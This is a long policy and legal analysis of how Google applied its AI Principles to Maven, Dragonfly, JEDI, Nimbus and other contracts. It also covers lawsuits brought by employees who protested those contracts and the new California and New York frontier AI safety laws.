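Most of the activists saw the outcome as a victory, as did the left-wing magazine Jacobin. Its introduction to *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon* (Kim, 2018) describes Google as "caving to employee pressure". But the outcome only partly met the letter's demands.

Staff had asked Google to cancel Maven immediately, but Google continued the work until the contract expired. Greene wrote that "Google Cloud honors its contracts". As with Boston Dynamics, Google chose to finish the existing work and not seek more.

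Google employees had also asked for a policy against all warfare technology. Google instead published a list of things it would not do, which included weapons but allowed other military work. C4ISRNET called the result a "hard-no" only on AI built specifically for weapons, with "softer no's" elsewhere. Its example was software that analyses drone video. Google could supply it to warn a patrol of an ambush, but probably not to find the best moment to attack a camp, even though the code would be identical.

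Google didn't say whether Maven would have failed the new rules. Greene promised only to complete the work in a way that was "consistent with our AI principles". This implied that Google could work on Maven for nine more months without breaking those rules. Thousands of its staff regarded the project as warfare technology and had demanded the rules because of it.

The letter had also asked Google to "enforce" the policy, and staff gained least on this request. The principles gave them no vote, no seat on a reviewing body and no way to appeal. Their informal standing improved because they could now quote a clause about weapons instead of only a maxim about evil, but managers would still decide what the clause covered.

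### Who took over the work

Managers used that power before the contract had ended. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's cloud. Google would provide only basic computing, he wrote, not its AI services. He did not name the company, but said that Google's internal ethics review had approved it and that the handover was consistent with the AI Principles, which Google had written because of Maven.

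*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

Two larger firms, Microsoft and Amazon, stepped in after Google left, according to contracts found by Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist, and described in Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. Palantir, the data-analysis company to which the letter had compared Google unfavourably, became the main contractor. By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington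 think tank CSIS.

The protest therefore changed what Google did but didn't stop Maven. One member of the Maven team thinks Google's resistance did harm by delaying the use of AI on drone video. He wrote that without the delay, the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived, a claim nobody can test. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say such systems will save lives, but "they don't really specify how".

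Later events bore out the protesting academics' 2018 warning that commanders would be tempted to cut back human review as they came to trust the software. Manson quotes an officer who described approving the system's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, whose troops used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine in 2022, agreed with her that it was a weapons system. By 2022, Maven ran on Palantir's platform, and Google had left the project three years earlier.

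## Applying Google's AI Principles to later projects, 2018 to 2024

Two months after Google published its AI Principles, employees revolted over a project that seemed to break them. Since early 2017, Google engineers had been building Dragonfly, a search app for China that would censor results to satisfy the Chinese government. The blacklist included "human rights" and "student protest", and the design tied each person's searches to a phone number, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it. In July 2018, a month after the principles came out, search chief Ben Gomes told the team to get the app ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". Most staff learned of Dragonfly only in August, when The Intercept revealed it.

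### The Dragonfly letters

One prohibition in Google's AI Principles seemed to apply directly to Dragonfly, the company's censored search engine. Google had ruled out any technology whose purpose goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* reported that two employees emailed colleagues saying that Dragonfly "violates our AI principles".

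The letter they were circulating made a different argument. Its signers left the ethics of Dragonfly to be discussed "elsewhere" and complained about how Google made decisions. Google had chosen to build Dragonfly in secret and had carried on after publishing the principles, which to them made clear that "the Principles alone are not enough". The full text, in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership*, contains four demands:

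- an ethics review structure that includes rank-and-file employees;
- ombudspeople, with staff having a say in who they are;
- enough transparency for individuals to make an ethical choice about what they work on;
- published "ethical test cases", including assessments under the AI Principles of Dragonfly, Maven and Airgap GCP, a version of Google's cloud sealed off from other networks for sensitive customers.

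The organisers' email explained why they wanted a process as well as a cancellation. Fighting each dubious project in turn was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", they wrote, and it assumed that employees knew about the project. Employees who didn't know about a project couldn't invoke the clause that forbade it, so the organisers asked for a formal role in the process. About 1,400 people signed within weeks, and more than 1,700 eventually did, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company’s secretive China search project*.

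Meyer (2018) pointed out in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* that the signers were following an instruction in Google's code of conduct. He also noted that Google's mission, to organise the world's information and make it "universally accessible", did not help settle the dispute. One employee told BuzzFeed News that censorship directly contradicted the mission, while others thought the mission obliged Google to be in China, whatever that took.

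Management mostly declined to debate Dragonfly with employees. Staff waited two weeks for a company meeting where they could ask about it. Meanwhile, Google cut off access to the project's code and some of its documents. After someone leaked what was said at the meeting, Google stopped remote employees from watching such meetings on their own computers.

When Google's leaders did defend the project, they talked about benefits. *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (Gallagher, 2018) lists a report that Pichai told senators in October that a censored engine could provide "broad benefits". John Hennessy, Alphabet's chair, said he didn't know whether Chinese users would gain on balance. He added that "anybody who does business in China compromises some of their core values" (The Intercept, 2018). These statements might be relevant to a test that weighs benefits against harms, but the human-rights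 clause had no exception for benefits. Google could have argued more convincingly that a search engine's purpose is to inform people, with censorship only a condition of entry, or that a blacklist isn't AI.

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, raised the human-rights clause with his managers. He worked on searches in many languages, so Google could have used his work in Dragonfly without telling him. After these talks he decided to resign, and he left on 31 August. He told The Intercept (2018) that the China plan violated the clause. "What are Google's ethical red lines?" he asked. "We already wrote some down, but now we seem to be crossing those." His resignation letter also drew on the clause against surveillance that violates international norms, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Google said only that it did not comment on individual employees.

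Poulson believed that about five people had quit over Dragonfly and was surprised there weren't more. In September he wrote to a Senate committee that the project "directly contradicts" the AI Principles, according to MediaPost's *Former Google Scientist Asks Senators For Answers On China Censorship Search Project*.

On 27 November a group of employees published an open letter under their own names, joining Amnesty International in calling on Google to cancel Dragonfly. By noon the next day, 407 had signed. In the letter, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product*, the signers appealed to the values that had drawn them to Google, including "its previous position on Chinese censorship and surveillance", but didn't mention the AI Principles.

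That position dated from 2010, when Google shut the censored search engine it had run in China for four years and Brin said he saw "earmarks of totalitarianism" there. It was arguably better to quote than the clause in the AI Principles, because Google had already answered the same question about the same kind of product in the same country, which left little to interpret. The company replied that its work on search in China was "exploratory" and that it was "not close to launching", though the Dragonfly team had been working towards a launch between January and April 2019.

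### Why Google dropped Dragonfly

Work on Dragonfly had effectively ended by mid-December 2018, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018). The most direct cause was a dispute with Google's own privacy reviewers. Engineers had taken data on what people in China searched for from 265.com, a Google-owned Chinese web directory, and used it to work out which results to block. Company procedure requires privacy staff to review that kind of analysis, but they learned of it from the press in August and confronted the executives in charge. Google then told the engineers to stop using the data, which one source called "integral to Dragonfly". The teams had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead, and Google moved several groups of engineers to other work.

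The reviewers had what the letter's signers wanted, a procedure that others had to satisfy, but it covered users' data rather than the AI Principles. It had also failed once already, and worked only after the leak. In 2017 Yonatan Zunger, the engineer responsible for Dragonfly's privacy review, warned in a report that Google would be expected to function as part of China's system of policing and surveillance. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality, according to Zunger and three other people. Senior leaders held the meeting meant for discussing the report without notifying Zunger. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018) reported that reviewers also approved parts of the code after colleagues told them that it involved no user data, and later concluded that those colleagues had deliberately misled them.

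The case that staff protest halted Dragonfly therefore rests more on the leak than on the petitions. Two people familiar with the plans said leaks and the backlash inside and outside Google had forced executives to shelve the project, at least for a while. Executives had feared such a backlash. They threatened to fire people who talked, and one employee said their greatest worry was that internal opposition would slow them down. Yet Google kept working on Dragonfly for months after the August letter.

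Politicians also opposed the plan. A bipartisan group of senators called it "deeply troubling", and Vice President Mike Pence demanded that Google end it. Pichai told a House committee on 11 December that Google had no plans to launch "right now". But Google had apparently begun moving the teams to other data some weeks earlier, so the hearing can't have caused the change. Political pressure may have made executives less willing to look for a way around the change.

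Google also needed Beijing's approval to launch Dragonfly, and managers told the team that the main barrier was the trade war between the United States and China, which had slowed the talks. Google might have missed its launch date even without a protest.

The privacy dispute, which arose because of the leak, best explains why the work stalled when it did. Congress probably did more to stop Google from reviving the project. In March 2019 employees reported some 900 changes to Dragonfly's code since December, which Google dismissed as "wholly inaccurate speculation" (TechSpot, 2019). Google vice president Karan Bhatia said "we have terminated that" only in July 2019, when Senator Josh Hawley pressed him (transcript in Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). Much of the inside account comes from anonymous sources who spoke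 to a single publication, and none of them described anyone with authority over Dragonfly testing it against the AI Principles.

### The JEDI withdrawal

While Google avoided the question of whether Dragonfly broke the principles, it cited them to explain its withdrawal from the competition for a Pentagon contract. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, was a $10 billion plan to put much of the Defense Department's computing on one company's cloud. Google withdrew on 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due. "We couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI principles," it said in a statement printed in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. It also said that parts of the contract fell outside the government certifications it held at the time.

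Google had substantial practical reasons not to bid for the Pentagon contract. It had provisional clearance to handle government data at a "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, as Firstpost noted. The Pentagon insisted on a single winner, and competitors thought the requirements favoured Amazon. Google said it would have bid for parts of the work if several companies could have shared it. This could mean that Google wanted to choose the harmless parts, or equally that it expected to lose and preferred to give an ethical reason. Aileen Black, a Google executive, said the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts that used several clouds, including at the Pentagon (Edwards, 2018).

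Staff may also have contributed to the practical obstacle. Bloomberg had reported in June that a group of Google engineers refused to build air-gap technology that would have helped the company win sensitive military work. They refused before the AI Principles existed, so their refusal was not based on them.

Google didn't say which principle JEDI might have broken. Detrick (2018) reported in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* that some people also wondered why the principles ruled out the Pentagon contract while Google kept working on Dragonfly. Still, Google's stated reason set a demanding standard, because it treated uncertainty about how a customer would use a general-purpose cloud as grounds for refusing to sell it. Google responded very differently when employees later objected to cloud contracts on those grounds.

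### How the internal review worked

In December 2018 Google announced a formal process for reviewing new projects, products and deals against the AI Principles. Google said it had already completed more than 100 reviews. A "responsible innovation" team made the initial assessments. Its members included ethicists, human rights specialists, social scientists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on particular cases, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest ones. 9to5Google observed that Google did not publicly name the members or leaders of these groups.

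The cloud division later set up two committees of its own, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). One reviewed products. The other reviewed early-stage deals and consisted of four senior executives, who all had to agree.

The reviews sometimes led Google to give up business. In 2018 the executive council backed a proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. The cloud committees turned down several custom systems for judging who should get credit because the systems might discriminate by race or gender, and Google then paused all such work. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes another case, in which reviewers let researchers publish a paper on synthetic speech but Google withheld the code because of the risk of misuse.

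Tulsee Doshi, who led Google's work on fairness and responsible AI, told Synced (2020) that "any Googler" could request a review of a product, a research paper or a partnership. A year later, Google encouraged staff "at any level" to apply for one. An engineer who objected to a contract therefore had somewhere to send the objection, which nobody had during Project Maven.

Google presented its AI Principles review process mainly as a service for teams that wanted advice on their own work. In its published examples, a team asks for help and usually gets approval with conditions. Google did not describe any right for employees on other teams who objected to a project to present a case, see the reasoning behind a decision or appeal it. The Dragonfly organisers had also pointed out that employees can't request a review of a project they don't know exists.

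Google set up a review structure without the rank-and-file representatives requested in the August 2018 letter. It offered employees advisory roles instead. In one programme, 27 fellows chosen from 191 applicants wrote hypothetical case studies for reviewers to consider. Google also published real case studies, on subjects such as gender in translation, but not the assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and Airgap that the letter's signers had requested. It had also promised an external advisory group, which it announced in March 2019 and scrapped less than two weeks later, after thousands of employees objected to one of the members.

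The review had two further limits for dissenting employees. The cloud committee on deals covered custom AI "beyond our generally available products", so it would not review a government's purchase of only Google's standard services. Reviewers also softened a prohibition clause when they applied it. The 2018 surveillance clause had left its "internationally accepted norms" undefined, but Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) names legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality as a minimum set, which gave employees a firmer standard to quote.

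In the same update, however, Google credits the new surveillance framework with helping to explain "how social benefit outweighs the potential for harm" in a review of Dynamic World, a set of satellite maps of land use. Reviewers who weigh benefits against harm are applying a balancing test, but the clause contained no exception for benefits. The maps look harmless, though, and may not have come close to violating it. Google also put contract terms in the first layer of its safeguards, which restrict the customer, while the AI Principles restricted Google itself.

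### Border agencies and police

In August 2019, Google employees petitioned the company not to supply US border and immigration agencies until those agencies stopped abusing human rights. Customs and Border Protection was then looking for a cloud provider. The human-rights clause in Google's AI Principles was the most relevant to such a contract, but it concerns the purpose of a technology, and the petitioners objected to the customer. Storing customs records is not an unlawful purpose, even if the agency renting the cloud service also mistreats migrants.

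Ten months later, Bergen (2020) noted in *Google workers ask CEO to end company’s work with police* that Google had not answered the demand. The workers Google fired in November 2019 included some who had campaigned against the border work, and three of those fired later sued.

In June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, more than 1,600 employees asked Pichai to stop selling technology to police forces. According to Bergen, they based their case on Google's stated opposition to racism and police misconduct. Pichai had announced a $175 million package for Black businesses and job seekers the week before. "We should not be in the business of profiting from racist policing," the employees wrote. Their main example was a contract to supply Gmail, Google Drive and similar office software to the police in Clarkstown, New York. Black Lives Matter had sued Clarkstown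 and its police in 2017, alleging that officers "illegally surveilled" protesters.

Google refused. A spokeswoman said the company had "longstanding terms of use for generally available computing platforms" and that police departments could keep using those platforms. Amazon had just suspended police use of its facial recognition for a year, and Microsoft had said it would not sell the technology to police until the government regulated it. Google had less to give up on facial recognition because it had been withholding a general-purpose version since 2018.

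The refusal is easy to defend in the Clarkstown case. Few people would want an email provider to vet every customer's politics, and the AI Principles don't obviously apply to email. Because a general statement against racism sets an aim, management can also say it is pursuing that aim in other ways. Google said it was reviewing more than 500 product suggestions from employees on combating systemic racism. But if Google applied the same argument to everything on its cloud, the argument would cover far more than email.

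### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract awarded in 2021. Employees at both companies opposed the contract from the start because they feared Israel would use the technology to watch and control Palestinians. Those fears matched the clauses on surveillance and human rights in Google's AI Principles. The protests grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023.

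Google answered much as it had over the police. It said that Nimbus was for Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud, and that they had agreed to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also said the work was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. In April 2024 TIME reported seeing a draft contract under which Google would bill Israel's defence ministry for consulting. The draft didn't prove a breach, because a defence ministry can use a cloud for ordinary tasks such as payroll, but it made Google's denial depend heavily on the words "relevant to weapons". Employees could not check what the ministry did.

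On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including that of the cloud division's chief executive, Thomas Kurian. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all. It said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, while the organisers said some had only been nearby. Pichai told staff that the company was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. The occupation gave Google a reason to punish the protesters that didn't depend on whether Nimbus complied with the AI Principles. But colleagues who had only wanted to ask about Nimbus could see that protest had become riskier since Maven, when Google held town halls for its critics.

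A month later, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter to management that relied directly on the principles. TIME reported in August that the signers cited Nimbus but said they were not taking a position on the geopolitics of any particular conflict. They argued that any involvement with militaries or weapons makers went against DeepMind's mission and Google's AI Principles. This overstated the principles, which expressly allowed some military work. Their position was closer to the broader promise that DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014.

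The signers asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to create a body to prevent such use in future. Like the Dragonfly signers six years earlier, they wanted a formal say in how such decisions were made, as well as a decision on one customer. Google had an elaborate review process by then, but the signers evidently didn't think it was enough.

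Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that the terms of service legally bound cloud customers. Google told TIME that it complied with its AI Principles. Four employees said in August that they had received no meaningful response.

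Ibrahim's answer accepted that the principles applied but did not address the disputed question of whether Google "deploys" a technology when it rents it to a government through the cloud. In the JEDI statement, Google had said it needed assurance about the customer's plans before it would bid. With Nimbus, it asked employees to accept the customer's agreement to a set of terms as sufficient assurance. Google never told the signers whether "deploys" covered cloud services, and nine months after they wrote, it deleted the clauses on weapons and surveillance.

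## Whether courts and regulators will enforce a value statement for employees

Google could leave the DeepMind signers' question about the word "deploys" unanswered because nobody had the power to demand a reply. A court has that power once it accepts a case. Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, three of the engineers Google fired in November 2019, had campaigned against work for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Two years after the firings, they sued Google in Santa Clara County, California, arguing that "Don't be evil" was part of their employment contracts.

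### The "Don't be evil" lawsuit

As Love (2021) reported for Reuters, the engineers argued that the code of conduct made speaking up a contractual duty, and that Google broke their contracts by firing them for doing so. They thought it would be evil for Google to sell cloud technology to immigration authorities that were separating migrant children from their families.

WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* reports that the three former employees said they had signed conduct rules containing the motto when Google hired them. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said that juries interpret all sorts of contract terms and that this one was "not so 'out there' as to be unenforceable". She added that the motto had to mean something if Google could fire people for ignoring it. It probably does mean something, but a rule can bind staff without the employer promising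 to obey it too, just as a company can require its employees to be courteous without giving each of them a contractual right to courtesy.

ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don’t be evil' code* lists several other claims by the engineers. They said that Google had breached the covenant of good faith, a duty implied in every contract not to deprive the other side of the contract's benefits. They also said that they had been harmed by relying on the motto and that the firings violated California's public policy. One of them accused Google of slander for suggesting that she had given confidential documents to the press.

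The three did not all join Google under the same version of its code. When Google hired Duke in 2011 and Waldman in January 2018, the code still explained that the motto was partly about "doing the right thing more generally". By the time Rivers joined in February 2019, only the code's closing line still mentioned the motto. That line also included the instruction to speak up, which was the wording that mattered most to the contract claim.

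Google said it had fired the engineers for "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies, which restricted searches for "need to know" documents. The engineers replied that any employee could open the files and that they had warned colleagues to keep the information inside the company. Duke told Vice that staff had protested the policy when Google introduced it, because they saw that managers could use it against people they didn't like (Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*). Even if a court had accepted the code as a contract, the engineers would still have had to prove that Google fired them for speaking up and not for reading the files.

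### The labour board case

By then the engineers already had a case before the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law in most private workplaces. In 2020 the agency issued a complaint, which is an accusation that an administrative judge then tries, over two of the five disputed firings. Officials at first dismissed the claims of Rivers, Waldman and Duke, but reversed this after President Biden replaced the agency's general counsel. In May 2021 the agency wrote that Google had "arguably violated" labour law by firing the three, and the trial began in August.

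This case was about organising, so nobody had to decide whether Google had been evil. The agency alleged that Google had misused workplace policies, such as one on employees' calendars, to target organisers. It also alleged that Google had watched and interrogated them, and had dismissed some to discourage the rest. An attorney for Google told the agency that employees have no right to protest against the company's clients.

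Two disputes over evidence probably put more pressure on Google than the argument about its values. Judge Eleanor Laws ordered Kent Walker, by then the chief legal officer, to answer questions put on behalf of the fired workers, according to Fortune (2021). Another judge ordered Google to hand over documents about Project Vivian, its campaign to discourage staff from forming a union. The trial was on hold while the two sides fought over some 1,500 documents. Burgess said afterwards that the workers' side had strong leverage over Google.

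In March 2022, a single settlement ended both the labour board case and the "Don't be evil" lawsuit, O'Brien reported in *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*. The engineers withdrew the lawsuit on 17 March, and the last judge's order on the NLRB docket, *Google, LLC an Alphabet Inc., a single employer* (2019), is dated 19 March. A fifth fired worker, Laurence Berland, had settled separately in 2021. The terms of the joint deal are secret, none of the four fired workers it covered got their jobs back, and the documents stayed private. Google had denied retaliating and said it was pleased to avoid years of legal proceedings.

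Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether "Don't be evil" can be a contract term. Google didn't necessarily settle because it feared losing on that point, since settling also spared Walker from testifying and kept the documents out of public view. If the workers had won before the NLRB, it could have ordered Google to reinstate them with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages, and appeals can take years. Kathryn Spiers, one of the fired engineers, had spent two years on the case because she wanted her job back. She called the result about as much of a victory as the process allows, but said "this is not what worker power looks like".

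### When a code of conduct becomes a contract

The law would have made the engineers' case difficult if they had continued. In California, as in nearly every other US state, employment is "at will" unless the parties agree otherwise. Either side can end it at any time, for any reason the law doesn't prohibit. An employee who sues over a broken promise therefore has to show that the employer gave up some of that freedom.

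A handbook can be evidence that an employer agreed to limit dismissals. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), California's Supreme Court said that such a contract can arise from an employer's conduct even if nobody wrote it down. Courts look at personnel policies, length of service, assurances of continued employment and industry customs. Suppose a handbook promises that nobody will lose their job without good cause and two written warnings, and the company follows that procedure for years. If the company then dismisses a long-serving employee without warning, that employee has a decent claim.

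Employers responded by adding disclaimers, which typically say that the handbook is not a contract and that employment remains at will. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's Supreme Court had enforced a handbook's promises of job security but said that a clear and prominent disclaimer would have prevented this. California's Supreme Court gave handbook disclaimers less weight in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), treating them as evidence that doesn't by itself settle whether a job is at will. But an implied promise can't override a signed agreement that expressly makes the job at will. *Guz* also weakens the good-faith claim, because the court held that the covenant of good faith protects only what the contract already contains, so it can't make an at-will job secure.

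The motto fits these precedents badly because it isn't about job security. A ban on retaliation, such as the one in Google's code, fits better because it describes something the employer won't do to people who speak up. An engineer in the same position today would probably do better to base the claim on that ban and treat the motto as background.

Vagueness is another obstacle. A contract term has to be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken it. Advertising and securities law have a related idea called puffery, a claim so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. For example, Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued for fraud after the company's chief executive broke the ethics code that it had promoted to the public. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017, reasoning that such a code states aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will meet them.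 That decision doesn't govern employment contracts, but a judge who had to define "evil" would be tempted to reason the same way.

A prohibition clause would survive the vagueness objection more easily, because a court can find out whether a company built a weapon. Google, however, published its weapons clause on a public blog and did not offer it to engineers as a term of employment. An engineer could say that they took the job because of the clause, as the "Don't be evil" plaintiffs said of the motto. California allows a fraud claim when an employer lures someone into a job with a promise it never meant to keep. But Google kept the clause on its website for more than six years, which makes it hard to argue that the company was insincere from the start.

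An employer may be able to withdraw a promise even after it has become part of a contract. Pacific Bell had a policy of finding other work for managers whose jobs disappeared, and later withdrew it. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court held that an employer may end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as it doesn't take away benefits employees have already earned. By that reasoning, a company could withdraw a contractually binding value statement on the same conditions.

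The public-policy claim avoids most of these problems, because it applies even to at-will employees. It covers, for example, people fired for refusing to break the law or for reporting a crime. But California's courts look for the policy in constitutions, statutes and regulations, not in a company's own code. The employee therefore has to find a law that the company broke, which leaves little need for the code.

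### When labour law protects a protest about a product

Labour law gives employees a claim that doesn't depend on what their employer has promised. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The aid or protection must be at least partly for the workers themselves, which is a difficulty for people who protest against a contract.

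The Supreme Court read the phrase "mutual aid or protection" broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), where it protected employees who handed out a newsletter about the minimum wage and state labour laws. It also said that some causes are too remote from workers' interests as employees to count. In 1953, the court had upheld the firing of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, distributed handbills that attacked the station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The NLRB was similarly strict in 2004, when nursing-home staff called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. It held that the call was unprotected because the callers were worried about the patients, not their own working conditions.

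Protesters can sometimes connect their cause to working conditions. In 2024 the NLRB ruled for a Home Depot worker who had written "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on a work apron, because the message grew out of earlier complaints about racism in the store. A federal appeals court set that ruling aside in 2025. At Google, staff who objected to the rule on "need to know" documents were plainly objecting to a working condition. So was Spiers, who used a pop-up message to tell colleagues that they had "the right to participate in protected concerted activities". The petition against working with CBP was harder to defend on this ground, because it was mainly about migrants. Engineers who refuse to write targeting software fall in between, because they object both to the product and to their own duties.

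The clauses on weapons, surveillance and human rights in Google's AI Principles protect people outside the company. Quoting them helps employees persuade colleagues who have nothing to gain personally, but it makes the protest look less like a labour dispute. The Google settlement did not decide whether labour law covers political and social advocacy. The Communications Workers of America, the union that had brought some of the charges, said it would keep litigating to establish that it does.

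### A DeepMind engineer's claim in Britain

British law gives employees more grounds to challenge their employer, and a former research engineer at Google DeepMind is using it. The anonymous engineer had questioned Google's cloud services for Israel's defence ministry in internal forums, emails and flyers. They also helped organise a petition asking Google to restore the ban on weapons and surveillance tools that it dropped in 2025. Google's human resources staff then gave the engineer the strong impression that they should stop criticising the change or linking Google to the war in Gaza, according to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the engineer. Foxglove says Google dismissed the engineer in October 2025 after they distributed more flyers and posters.

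Google disputes the engineer's account of the dismissal, which Computer Weekly dates to September. A spokesperson said the account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that the company would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*.

The engineer has brought three claims in an employment tribunal: unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and mistreatment for whistleblowing. In Britain, once employees have worked long enough to qualify, their employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them and has to act reasonably. A tribunal could therefore consider whether dismissal was an excessive response to the posters. A Californian court would not normally consider that question for an at-will job.

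To count as a whistleblower, a worker must reasonably believe that the information they disclose shows certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime or the breach of a legal obligation, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A company's abandoned principles are not a legal obligation, so the engineer relies on the duty to prevent genocide under international law. That duty falls mainly on states, and Google will presumably argue that it doesn't apply to a cloud provider. But the Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) that a whistleblower who is wrong about the law is still protected if the belief was reasonable, so the engineer may not have to prove that Google broke international law.

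The engineer's discrimination claim relies on the belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. Tribunals have protected more contentious beliefs. One in Bristol ruled for David Miller, a professor whose university had dismissed him after he called Zionism racist and imperialist (11KBW's *Anti-Zionist academic successful in claim for philosophical belief discrimination*). Other tribunals don't have to follow that decision, and an employer can still discipline someone for the way they express a protected belief if its response is proportionate. The engineer's case may well depend on what the flyers said and where the engineer put them.

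None of the three claims depends on Google having published the AI Principles. The deleted pledge does help explain why the engineer spoke up, and if Google's HR staff did discourage criticism of the deletion, that is evidence about the company's motives. The engineer had filed the claim by the time Foxglove announced it in May 2026, but no tribunal had ruled.

### Safety frameworks in California and New York

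Two states have given legal force to one kind of company document, the frontier AI framework, which sets out how a developer assesses and reduces the risk that its most capable models will cause a catastrophe. The major developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the same.

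| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same |
| Maximum penalty for breaking it | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general |
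| Protection for staff who report a breach | A dedicated section and the general whistleblower law | The general whistleblower law only |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and the law on mottos and principles has no equivalent requirement. If a developer's framework says that outside experts will test whether every new model could help with biological weapons before release, and the developer skips the test to meet a deadline, it violates state law as well as breaking its promise. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

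The developer still decides most of what it promises. Both acts list subjects that a framework has to address, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but neither sets a maximum level of risk. New York's original act would have set one by banning the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it would also have required annual independent audits. The legislature dropped the ban and the audit requirement in amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. A developer can also weaken its framework, but within 30 days of any material change it has to publish the new version with a justification, which Google did not have to do when it rewrote its AI Principles.

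Employees cannot sue a developer for breaking its framework, but SB 53 lets some of them sue if the developer punishes them for reporting the breach or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. That rule would have been valuable to Rivers, Waldman and Duke, whose dispute with Google was largely about its real reason for firing them. A court can also order temporary relief while the case is pending and make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees.

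Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. This amounts to procedural standing for one kind of complaint, since the developer has to investigate and explain what it did. The developer doesn't have to delay a release in the meantime.

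These rights belong only to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A cloud engineer who notices a breach has to use California's general whistleblower law instead, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves that option and makes it more useful, because a company that breaks its own framework now violates the law.

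Whether SB 53 protects a disclosure also depends on who receives it. The law covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own managers and colleagues with power to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or the thousands of colleagues who might sign a petition. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one.

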